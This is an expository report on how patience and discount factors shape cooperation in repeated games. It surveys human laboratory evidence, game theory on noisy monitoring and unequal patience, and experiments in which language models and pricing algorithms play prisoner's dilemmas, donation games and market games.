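The pooled data in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey come from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. They fitted a statistical model to people's first moves and used it to estimate cooperation rates for a prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium threshold is 1/3 and whose risk-dominance threshold is 1/2:

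| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Players hardly respond to the chance of another round at first, but respond strongly once they have experience. They learn partly from the partners they happen to meet. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though their next partner was usually someone else. A group that starts slightly too pessimistic can therefore drift towards defection, although the same people might have learned to cooperate after a few better encounters.

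Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium only partly predicts how often players cooperate. By the seventh game, players cooperated on 14% of first moves where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 49% where it could, and 56% where it was also risk dominant. At a continuation probability of 0.75, cooperation could be an equilibrium under every set of payoffs in the data, yet first-round cooperation ranged from 0% to 76%. Rates were consistently high only when cooperation was worthwhile even for a player who thought their partner was quite unlikely to cooperate.

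These experiments vary the chance of another round, not the participants' own patience. The two play the same role in the formulas but may affect people differently. One study in the survey compared people's patience with their cooperation and found no correlation. This is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI agent with a low discount rate will cooperate more than other agents in the same game.

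The participants seem to cooperate for the reasons the theory gives. When experimenters let them make a separate choice that would count only if the current round was the last, they defected more in that choice. Three strategies account for most of their play: always defecting, grim trigger, and *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move.

### Mistaken punishments

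Cooperation is harder to sustain if the players cannot see exactly what the others did. Suppose two players see only a shared signal, which is bad with probability p when both cooperate and with a higher probability q when one defects. They have to punish after a bad signal, or defecting would carry no penalty. But if both are in fact cooperating, every bad signal is a false alarm, and, as Dal Bó and Fréchette point out, the players must punish even though they understand that nobody has defected.

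Suppose that a bad signal leads to permanent defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 2 more per round than mutual defection, and it survives each round with probability 1 − p. Its extra value is therefore 2/(1 − δ(1 − p)). Cheating gains 2 now and raises the chance of losing that extra value from the next round on by q − p. The gain fails to cover the expected loss if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p).

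With perfect signals (p = 0 and q = 1), the threshold is 0.5, as before. If p is 5% and q is 50%, the threshold rises to 0.71. If p is 5% and q is only 10%, the threshold reaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

Permanent punishment also gives patient players low payoffs when signals are noisy. With a p of 5% and a q of 50%, the first false alarm comes after 20 rounds on average. Players with a δ of 0.9 average 2.38 per round, because they care mostly about the rounds before the alarm. Players with a δ of 0.99 average only 1.34, because they care mostly about the rounds after cooperation ends. If these more patient players punish for three rounds and then cooperate again, their average rises to 2.74.

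Greater patience can't raise the average payoff much further. To deter a gain of 2, the punishment has to lower a player's payoff by at least 2/(q − p), or about 4.4, because cheating raises the chance of punishment by only 45 percentage points. Honest players suffer that loss in 5% of rounds, which lowers their average by about 0.22. As long as a bad signal leads both players to defect together, they can't average more than about 2.78 however patient they are, and only better signals would raise this limit.

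The limit arises because the signal does not reveal who cheated, so the punishment has to hurt both players. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can again reach almost any outcome above their minmax if the signals distinguish statistically between one player's cheating and another's. The players can then punish a suspected cheater by shifting payoffs to the other side, instead of lowering payoffs for both. In a treaty between AI agents, or between an agent and a government, a monitoring system that identifies the party at fault could therefore support cooperation more than extra patience on either side would.

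People adapt to noise much as they should according to these calculations. In one experiment in the survey, the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of 1/8 in most treatments, and both players saw only the resulting choices. Strategies that tolerated an occasional defection, or returned to cooperation after punishing one, accounted for 74% of play, compared with 47% without noise. Cooperation did not fall with noise in that experiment, but it did in another that used a different kind of signal.

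### When the partner's patience is unknown

The calculations so far treat δ as known, but a player may have little idea how patient its partner is. *Blackwell equilibria* avoid much of this difficulty. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* defines them, for games in which players see each other's actions, as strategies that remain a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever every player's discount factor is above some bound, even if the factors differ.

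In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and visible actions, grim trigger can sustain cooperation between any two players whose discount factors are above 0.5. An AI agent at 0.990 and an institution at 0.961 could therefore both rely on it without knowing each other's rate. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium whether or not the players know each other's rates. So is an unequal arrangement in which player B exploits player A every other round, if both discount factors are above 0.84.

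The definition of Blackwell equilibrium excludes strategies that require a player to choose at random between two actions with different immediate payoffs. A player will randomise only if future payoffs exactly offset the immediate difference, and the size of that offset depends on δ. If the player is indifferent over a whole range of discount factors, they must also be indifferent at δ = 0, where only the current round counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, so no Blackwell equilibrium can have a player randomise between cooperating and defecting.

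When players can see each other's actions, requiring strategies to work without exact knowledge of δ makes little difference. A version of the folk theorem still holds, but the lowest payoff to which a player can be held is somewhat higher. In one of the paper's examples, the harshest punishment holds a player to a payoff of 1/2, but the punisher has to randomise between two actions, one of which always gives it a higher payoff. The harshest punishment that works without exact knowledge of δ holds the player to 3/4.

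If each player instead receives a private signal, and the errors in the two signals are independent, permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that has seen a bad signal cannot tell whether its partner expects to be punished, so it has no strict reason to punish. Strategies that overcome this problem require players to be exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing, which is impossible when δ is unknown. Two AI agents that each keep a private log of the other's conduct would face the same problem. A shared record that both accept would replace the private signals with a public one. The paper proves a more favourable result for public signals, provided that they help to identify who cheated.

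Blackwell equilibrium still assumes that everyone is patient enough. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, Maor and Solan (2014) drop that assumption and derive the conditions under which players who are unsure of each other's discount factors can cooperate fully by playing grim trigger.

Doubt about patience can prevent cooperation even when both players are above the threshold. Suppose A has a δ of 0.55 and B has a δ of 0.9. A will cooperate only if it is at least 69% confident that B will too, so if A thinks there is an even chance that B is too impatient, A defects. B needs only a 6% chance that A will cooperate, but if B knows what A believes, it expects A to defect and defects too. B's patience helps only if A has good evidence of it, and such evidence is scarce for language models.

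## How language models and learning algorithms respond to longer horizons

Researchers have tested language models in many of the repeated games that economists run with students. They vary the planning horizon by stating in the prompt how likely another round is, when the game will end, or how heavily the model should discount future payoffs. With simpler learning algorithms, the programmer builds the discount factor into the calculation.

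### Tournaments with a shrinking future

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Six of them began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, two of an OpenAI model, and two of a Google Gemini model. Every player played every other player in each of five phases. Strategies that scored above average tended to gain copies in the next phase, and weak ones died out.

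Before every move, each model received the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise its total score. The chance of ending was 10%, 25% or 75%, which gives continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Only the last of these is below the cooperation threshold of 0.5. The models cooperated on these shares of their moves:

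| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% |

With a 75% termination probability, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, which is optimal in theory, and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, although its average score per move was only slightly lower (2.17 against 2.21). Gemini's smaller decline in cooperation between 10% and 25% is harder to justify, because most of the standard strategies in the tournament rewarded cooperation. At 25%, where the continuation probability is 0.75, trying cooperation raises the expected score if there is at least a 20% chance that the partner is following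 grim trigger.

GPT-4o mini seems to have cooperated more when matches were likely to end sooner, but much of that rise may come from the length of the matches. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so most moves are opening moves, when the opponent has not yet done anything to punish. In the longer matches at 10%, GPT-4o mini cooperated only about 16% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, which lowered its overall rate. A model that always opened by cooperating and then retaliated would therefore cooperate more often in short matches without changing its strategy. The 96% figure also rests on only 194 decisions. It is good evidence that the model failed to adapt to a short future, but weak evidence that a short future made it more willing to cooperate. Some further evidence for greater willingness is that, between 10% and 25%, GPT-4o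 mini became more likely to return to cooperation after successfully exploiting a partner, from 33% to 56%.

The models also wrote a short explanation before each move, almost 32,000 in all. In a sample of these, Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 94% and the OpenAI models in 76%. In one explanation from the 75% tournament, Gemini wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, and cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as evidence that the written reasoning determines the move, though a single error is not enough to establish this. In the same tournament, GPT-4o mini cited the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust in case the game went on.

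Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Random and fixed endings

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's comparison of random and fixed endings, using six language models. Each player earned 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator 10. These payoffs give a cooperation threshold of 0.54. The experimenters told the models either the chance of another round (0, 0.5 or 0.75) or the exact number of rounds (1, 2 or 4).

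The last two columns below are simple averages of the results for individual models:

| Ending | People | All six models | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round 0 | 9% | 33% | 81% | 9% |
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% | 31% | 9% |
| Chance of another round 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 83% | 20% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 21% | 31% | 16% |
| Chance of another round 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 82% | 14% |
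| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% | 36% | 18% |

The first two rows describe the same game, since a game with no chance of another round has exactly one round. People treated the two alike, as did four of the models on average, but the two Claude models did not. Claude 3.5 cooperated on every move when told that the chance of another round was zero, but on only 37.5% of moves when told that there would be one round. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning a possible future may prompt cooperation even when no further round is possible. The other four models cooperated slightly less with a 0.75 chance of continuing than with exactly four rounds, which is the opposite of what people did.

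OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, defected on at least 91% of moves in every condition. At a continuation probability of 0.75, mutual cooperation could have been an equilibrium and would have earned them nearly twice as much per round. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so their behavior is still consistent with equilibrium play.

The comparison with people is inexact because the human figures pool Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs, while Zheng and colleagues list only one set for the models. The prompt also described each model as an undergraduate recruited for a research project, so its choices may imitate a student's.

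### A known last round

When both players know which round is the last, backward induction rules out cooperation in every round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers under this condition. The tests covered 38 games, most of them ten rounds long, and every prompt stated the number of rounds.

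Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds and still did so in 56% to 57% of tenth rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% until the ninth, then defected every time in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

Interpreting these patterns requires taking the opponents into account. The larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus, played only against fixed strategies, which do not use backward induction. Against tit-for-tat, a player does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth and last round. With Axelrod's payoffs this earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, compared with 30 for constant cooperation and 14 for constant defection. Gemini 3 Pro played much as a player expecting tit-for-tat would. Affonso compares its play to a theory in which players build a reputation for cooperating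 to exploit it at the end.

Affonso interprets the Claude models' final-round cooperation as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not apply backward induction. Patience cannot explain this cooperation, because nothing follows the last round. The decline from 99% to 57% is also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after an opponent had defected, so opponents' defections could account for much of the decline.

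Cooperation rates changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once and the trial counts are inconsistent. The two parts of the study reportedly produced 54,560 and about 3,300 trials, but the stated total is 51,906. Affonso never varied the ending, so the study cannot separate the effect of a known last round from a model's general tendency to cooperate.

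Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, report a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs in which the players could exchange messages. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the models did not know this. Cooperation averaged between 89% and 95% across the blocks of rounds and did not collapse at the end. The first version of the paper compared this result with the theory for games with a known last round, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun later withdrew the comparison because the models had no known last round to reason back from.

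Their audit also found a technical fault that could distort measurements of sensitivity to the horizon. A limit on answer length caused some models to return nothing, and the software silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. If the software records every missing answer as a defection, a model that returned nothing can appear to ignore the future.

### Stated discount factors

Of these experiments, the one in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying patience itself. Nine agents played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 5. No two agents met twice, so the recipient could not return the favour. But it could post a public message about the donor, which later donors could read before deciding whether to help.

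Agents alternated between the two roles. Suppose that an agent loses all future help if it once refuses to give. By cooperating, it can then expect −1 now, 5 in the next round, −1 in the one after, and so on. The stream is worth

(5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²),

which is positive if δ is above 0.2. Zhu and colleagues tested one value below this threshold and two above it, with five runs for each model:

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
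|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini came close to the theoretical pattern. In one explanation at δ = 0.5, DeepSeek put the value of cooperating at about 2, which matches the formula. GPT-4o mini almost always gave, whatever the discount factor. Some averages are imprecise, with standard errors of about 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at δ = 0.1 and 24 for Qwen at δ = 0.99.

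A high discount factor did not produce cooperation by itself. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models in the table as reasoning models. At δ = 0.99, none of these four cooperated without the public messages, because refusing then had no later consequences for the donor. When the prompt stated that the game would last exactly 36 rounds, they cooperated at most 2% of the time even with messages, while GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96% of the time.

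In the main tests, the prompt also included advice to use backward induction in games with a fixed end and the one-shot deviation principle in games without one. Even without this advice, o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode cooperated in every round of the games without a fixed end at δ = 0.99.

The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, gave it a discount factor δ, and told it to maximise its discounted payoff. When o4-mini went from 1% cooperation to 97%, it was following a different instruction, and its own patience had not changed.

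Such results complicate the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public goods games, where everyone benefits from contributions but each player would rather let others make them. Zhu and colleagues argue that such models respond to incentives and will cooperate when it benefits them. That does not fully explain why o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected at a continuation probability of 0.75, where cooperation could have benefited them. The studies used different models, games and prompts, and an agent instructed to be far-sighted may look for long-term gains that it would otherwise miss.

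### Pricing algorithms

With a *Q-learning* algorithm, the discount factor is more than an instruction. The algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted total it will earn by taking action a in situation s. If the action earns a profit π and leads to situation s′, the new estimate is

(1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)],

where η is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The δ in this formula is patience in the sense used in repeated games, though the programmer chooses its value.

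In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let such algorithms set prices in a simulated market. With two firms and a δ of 0.95, the algorithms typically learned to charge well above the competitive price, without communicating or being instructed to collude. When the experimenters forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This resembles the temporary punishments that sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Profits fell towards the competitive level as the experimenters lowered δ, which also fits the theory.

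Later work showed that high prices do not require patience. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, studied algorithms that gave no weight to future profits. Prices could approach the monopoly level when an algorithm learned only from the price it had charged, but fell to the competitive level when it also worked out what other prices would have earned. Future punishment cannot deter an algorithm with a δ of 0, so the high prices came from the way it learned. A regulator therefore could not infer from high prices that the algorithms were patient, or count on a lower δ to bring prices down.

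Algorithms can also collude more than people do. Werner (2021), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put Q-learning algorithms and human participants in the same simulated market, and found that prices in two-firm markets tended to be higher when algorithms set them. This comparison does not isolate the effect of patience.

Language models can reach high prices without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms and asked it to pursue long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level, and seemingly minor changes in the prompt's wording affected how far they rose.

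### Gathering apples and sharing a lake

Patience can also make learning agents more aggressive. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to collect apples that grew back after a delay. An agent could fire a beam that briefly removed its rival from the game. Firing earned no reward, but it let the agent collect apples alone until the rival returned. Agents with higher discount factors learned to attack more readily, except when apples were so plentiful that a rival made little difference.

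This is the reverse of what happens in the prisoner's dilemma because attacking in the apple game brings an immediate loss and a later gain, whereas defecting in the dilemma brings the gain first and the loss later. A higher δ favours whichever action has the delayed benefit, whether that is keeping a promise or removing a competitor.

The best-known shared-resource experiment with language models is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. From a full lake, they can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, without reducing the stock. Most of the models tested overfished until the stock collapsed.

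The experimenters then added a sentence to the prompt stating how much each agent could take before the stock began to shrink if everyone took the same amount. With this addition, the agents sustained the lake for longer. The sentence gave them a forecast without changing how much they valued future catches, so at least part of the original failure seems to have come from poor foresight. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same may also have worked as a moral appeal, and the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

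### Following a horizon and having one

No language model in these experiments kept its winnings, and most prompts gave the model a goal and some information about the horizon. The experiments therefore measure whether a model can choose moves that suit the future described to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini often could, GPT-4o mini mostly could not, and Claude 3.5's moves depended on how the experimenters described the future.

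The same model can cooperate at very different rates in similar games, although a fixed degree of patience should produce similar behavior. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 88% of moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, where each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and on 50% in Affonso's cooperation games. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 85% and 28.5%. These gaps show that a cooperation rate from one setting is a poor predictor of the rate in another. Matches lasted about ten rounds on average in the first study and usually exactly ten in the second, but the gaps do not measure the effect of a known ending because the opponents and payoffs also differed.

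None of these experiments found a discount factor that stays the same across games for a given model. To test for one, experimenters would have to leave δ out of the prompt, vary only the delay before a reward that the model has been shown to work for, and check whether the same discount rate predicts its choices under different wordings. Until someone does this, it is safest to assume that an AI agent's patience in a repeated game depends on the model version and the prompt.

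## Repeated games between players of unequal patience

The cooperation threshold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma applies to each player separately, so one patient player is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose A has a δ of 0.9 and B has a δ of 0.4, and they play with Axelrod's payoffs, where the threshold is 0.5. A would be willing to cooperate forever, but B's discounted payoff is 5 from cooperating and about 5.7 from defecting, so B defects. A can foresee this and defects too, which leaves A with 10 instead of 30.

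A can keep cooperation going by giving B a larger share. If A pays B 0.4 at the end of every round in which both cooperated, B gets 3.4 a round. That stream is worth 3.4/0.6, or about 5.67, which is exactly what B would get by defecting. Any larger payment makes cooperation the better choice for B. With a payment of 0.4, A keeps 2.6 a round, worth 26 in total, which is far better than 10.

A can pay B at most 1.6 a round without being tempted to defect itself. B needs a payment of 2 − 4δ, where δ is B's discount factor, so the payment rises as B becomes less patient. If δ is below 0.1, B needs more than 1.6 and cooperation fails.

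### Market shares in a cartel

The same reasoning applies to firms that fix prices. In Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, two firms with the same costs sell the same product, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. The firms agree to charge the monopoly price and divide the market. A firm with share s earns that fraction of the monopoly profit every round. If it undercuts its partner slightly, it takes the whole profit once, and a permanent price war then leaves both firms with nothing. It therefore keeps to the agreement if s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

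s ≥ 1 − δ.

The two market shares add up to 1, so the firms can collude only if their discount factors add up to at least 1. Firms with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 can collude, but not with equal market shares, because the patient firm needs at least 10% of the market and the impatient one at least 60%.

The length of a round here is the time it takes to detect cheating, since a cheat keeps the whole profit until then. Andersson's model is about firms, but the formula gives a minimum share for any player whose yearly discount rate is known:

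| Player | Yearly rate | Minimum share if detection takes one year | Minimum share if detection takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Human institution | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Officeholder who cares only about the present tenure | 29% | 25% | 58% |
| AI agent that values nothing after retirement | 56% | 43% | 81% |

If detection takes three years, the patient AI agent has to leave the officeholder at least 58%. If the AI agent instead values nothing after retirement, it and the officeholder would together need 139%, so no division could keep them both to an agreement.

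The minimum shares usually leave room for many agreements, and the firms still have to choose one. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In this market the product is

s₁s₂/[(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)].

The discount factors affect the size of this product but not which split maximises it. The firms therefore share the market equally if both discount factors are at least 0.5. If one firm's discount factor is below 0.5, it would cheat on an equal split, so it has to receive more than half, which means that patience is not always an advantage.

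Andersson has the firms take turns making offers instead, which favours the patient firm because it loses less by waiting. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 and the patient firm making the first offer, haggling alone would leave the impatient firm about 6% of the market. The need to keep it from cheating raises its share to 60%. If the AI agent and the institution in the table negotiated once a year and could detect cheating within a year, haggling would give the institution about 20%, well above the 4% needed to keep it from cheating, and leave the AI agent 80%. Impatience improves a player's terms only if it is severe enough that the player would otherwise break the agreement.

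### Bargaining before enforcement

Patience can also delay an agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either could break the deal. Both have the same discount rate, and each holds out for the deal it prefers. Patience makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also makes each state more willing to hold out, since the state gives more weight to the future benefits of better terms and loses less by waiting.

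Suppose one deal gives the states 0.7 and 0.3 a year, the other reverses these payoffs, and each state loses 0.1 a year while there is no agreement. If neither gives way immediately, the expected delay under Fearon's formula is 0.5/r years, where r is the annual discount rate. The delay is 12.5 years at a rate of 4% and 50 years at 1%. States that could choose a compromise between the two deals might settle sooner.

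In *Rewarding Impatience*, Blaydes (2004) adapted this model to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, with discount factors that differ among members. She found that, past a critical level, states that discount the future more heavily tend to receive better production offers. She also reported that OPEC allowed its relatively poor, populous or unstable members to overproduce, which fits the model if those governments are less patient.

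The evidence from OPEC is weaker than the theory. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on ‘Rewarding Impatience’*, reported computer-related errors in the statistics and re-estimated them. Blaydes (2006) replied in *‘Rewarding Impatience’ Revisited* that the criticism concerned the statistical tests and not the model. There is a more basic problem if, according to *Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members produce. Poor members may then overproduce because they need the money and nobody stops them, rather than because the others reward their impatience.

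Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a cartel arrangement in which the less patient firms start with the largest share of the market and gradually give it up to the more patient ones. This timing suits both groups because the less patient firms put relatively more weight on early profits.

### Trading early payoffs for later ones

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, developed the general theory of how two players can trade payoffs over time. If both players discount at the same rate, moving payoffs between years cannot benefit both of them. If their rates differ, the patient player can give up early payoffs in return for later ones, and both can do better than under any fixed division.

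Suppose the AI agent with a yearly rate of 1% and the institution with a rate of 4% run a project that earns 100 a year. Either can walk away and earn 10 a year alone. Either can also seize one year's entire income, after which the project ends and both earn 10 a year. The table compares three plans by their discounted averages per year:

| Plan | Institution | AI agent | Institution's average from year 20 on |
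|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split every year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Institution takes everything for 20 years, AI agent takes everything afterwards | 55 | 82 | 0 |
| Institution takes everything for 20 years, then 15 a year | 62 | 70 | 15 |

The project earns no more under the second plan, but both players do better than with an equal split because each receives the years it values more. The first twenty years carry about 55% of the total weight for the institution but only 18% for the AI agent.

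By year 20, the institution has already received its part of the bargain, and the second plan gives it nothing from then on. It could earn 10 a year by walking away, so it breaks its promise. The AI agent can foresee this from the start and refuses the plan unless someone can enforce it, such as a court or a third party that holds the institution's assets as security.

The third plan needs no outside enforcement. If the institution seizes one year's income and then earns 10 a year, its average is 100 × 0.039 + 10 × 0.961, or about 13.5. The plan gives it 15, so it prefers to keep its promise. The AI agent has no reason to break the plan during its twenty lean years, because it is waiting for 85 a year. Doing without outside enforcement lowers the total of the two averages from 137 under the second plan to 131.

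Making both players more patient does not solve the problem. If both discount rates were a tenth as high, the institution's good years would last two centuries instead of two decades, but it would still refuse to go on with nothing afterwards. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that many such trades cannot be sustained, however patient the players are. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, compare the patient player to a lender and the impatient one to a borrower, who stops repaying once repayment would leave it with less than it can secure on its own.

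People make these trades in the laboratory when the promise is easy to keep. In the games in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, both players gained by coordinating, but one gained more. In nearly all the repeated games, the impatient player received the higher payoff for the first two or three rounds and the patient player did afterwards. The impatient player had little reason to back out, because refusing to coordinate would have lowered their own payoff too. The results therefore provide little evidence about trades in which the impatient player would gain by breaking their promise.

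A similar tension arises between an employer and an impatient employee. The employee's impatience is a reason to pay early, but the prospect of later pay keeps the employee working well. Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, found that the best long-term contracts generally alternate between favouring the employer and the employee, even if their circumstances stay the same.

### How far the trades can go

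In 2012 Chen and Takahashi extended the theory to more than two players. They showed that players can sustain a plan if each of them, at every point in the plan, expects clearly more than its minmax payoff from then on. In 2015 Sugaya extended the results to games in which players see only noisy public signals of each other's actions. He held the ratios between the players' discount rates fixed while making everyone more patient, and found that the requirement that each player get at least its minmax payoff at every point determines which payoffs they can sustain. His method does not show how to calculate them.

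Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) provide such a method in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*. They first show that, if the players' discount factors differ in the right way, every player can average almost the highest payoff available to any of them in a single round. With Axelrod's payoffs, that means nearly 5 each, compared with 3 each from constant cooperation. An impatient B would exploit a patient A for a long first phase, and A would then exploit B forever. Each would average close to 5 because B would put most weight on the first phase and A on the second.

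B would not keep its side of this bargain, because it can secure 1 a round by defecting. If the second phase mixes exploitation with mutual cooperation so that B averages at least 1, A can average at most about 4.33 a round in that phase, which is still well above 3.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also describe strategies that sustain such plans. If a player cheats during the first phase, the others punish it and then resume the plan where they left off. Players who carried out the punishment are rewarded in the second phase, so the early trade stays intact. Unlike Lehrer and Pauzner's strategies, these do not need a public lottery to coordinate the players' moves. This matters for firms because antitrust law may forbid the communication needed to arrange such a lottery.

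### Reputation with short-lived opponents

Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1989 that a patient player facing opponents who each play only once can get nearly the payoff it would get by making a binding commitment. Their proof depends on a limit to how often the player can surprise those opponents.

Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, illustrate this with a firm that sells to a new customer each round. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer buys an expensive or a cheap product without seeing the effort. Later customers can see what happened in earlier rounds. The payoffs, with the firm's first, are these:

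| | Customer buys expensive product | Customer buys cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always gets 1 more in the current round from low effort than from high effort, so in a single round it chooses low effort, the customer buys the cheap product, and each gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, customers would buy the expensive product and the firm would get 2.

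Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is honest, meaning that it always makes high effort. A customer buys the expensive product only if it puts the chance of high effort at one half or more. If a customer buys the cheap product, it must therefore have put the chance at one half or less. Let p be the probability that the firm is honest and q the probability of high effort, whether from an honest firm or from one that imitates honesty. After customers see high effort, Bayes' rule raises the probability of honesty to

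p/q.

Because q was at most one half, the probability of honesty at least doubles each time high effort surprises a customer. It never falls while the firm keeps making high effort, since q cannot exceed 1. Six surprises raise it from 1% to at least 64%, and every customer after that buys the expensive product. A firm that always makes high effort therefore loses at most six sales of the expensive product in any equilibrium.

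In the worst case, all six surprises come at the start. The firm then gets 0 for six rounds and 2 in every later round, for an average of 2δ⁶. If it meets one customer a year, the average is 1.88 at a discount rate of 1% and 1.57 at 4%, both well above the 1 it could secure through low effort. If customers initially put the chance of honesty at one in a million, there could be 19 surprises, and the averages would fall to 1.65 and 0.94. Only the firm with the 1% rate would then be sure to gain by building a reputation. With one customer a day, the firm could secure nearly 2 at either rate.

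The argument requires customers to believe at the start that there is some chance the other player is honest. An AI agent might meet this condition more easily than a person if outsiders could inspect its instructions or test copies of it. But customers would have to believe that the deployed agent behaves like the tested copy. A new model version could weaken the agent's reputation, since cooperation rates have changed greatly from one version to the next.

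### Long-lived opponents and noisy records

If the customer is also long-lived, the limit on surprises no longer protects the firm. A customer who plays once and buys the cheap product must doubt that the firm will exert high effort. A long-lived customer might expect high effort and still buy the cheap product, because it fears that buying the expensive one would lead the firm to cut its effort later. High effort then doesn't surprise the customer and may not improve the firm's reputation. Cripps and Thomas showed in 2003 that, when two players are equally patient, a small chance that one is committed leaves a wide range of possible equilibrium payoffs, much as in the folk theorem.

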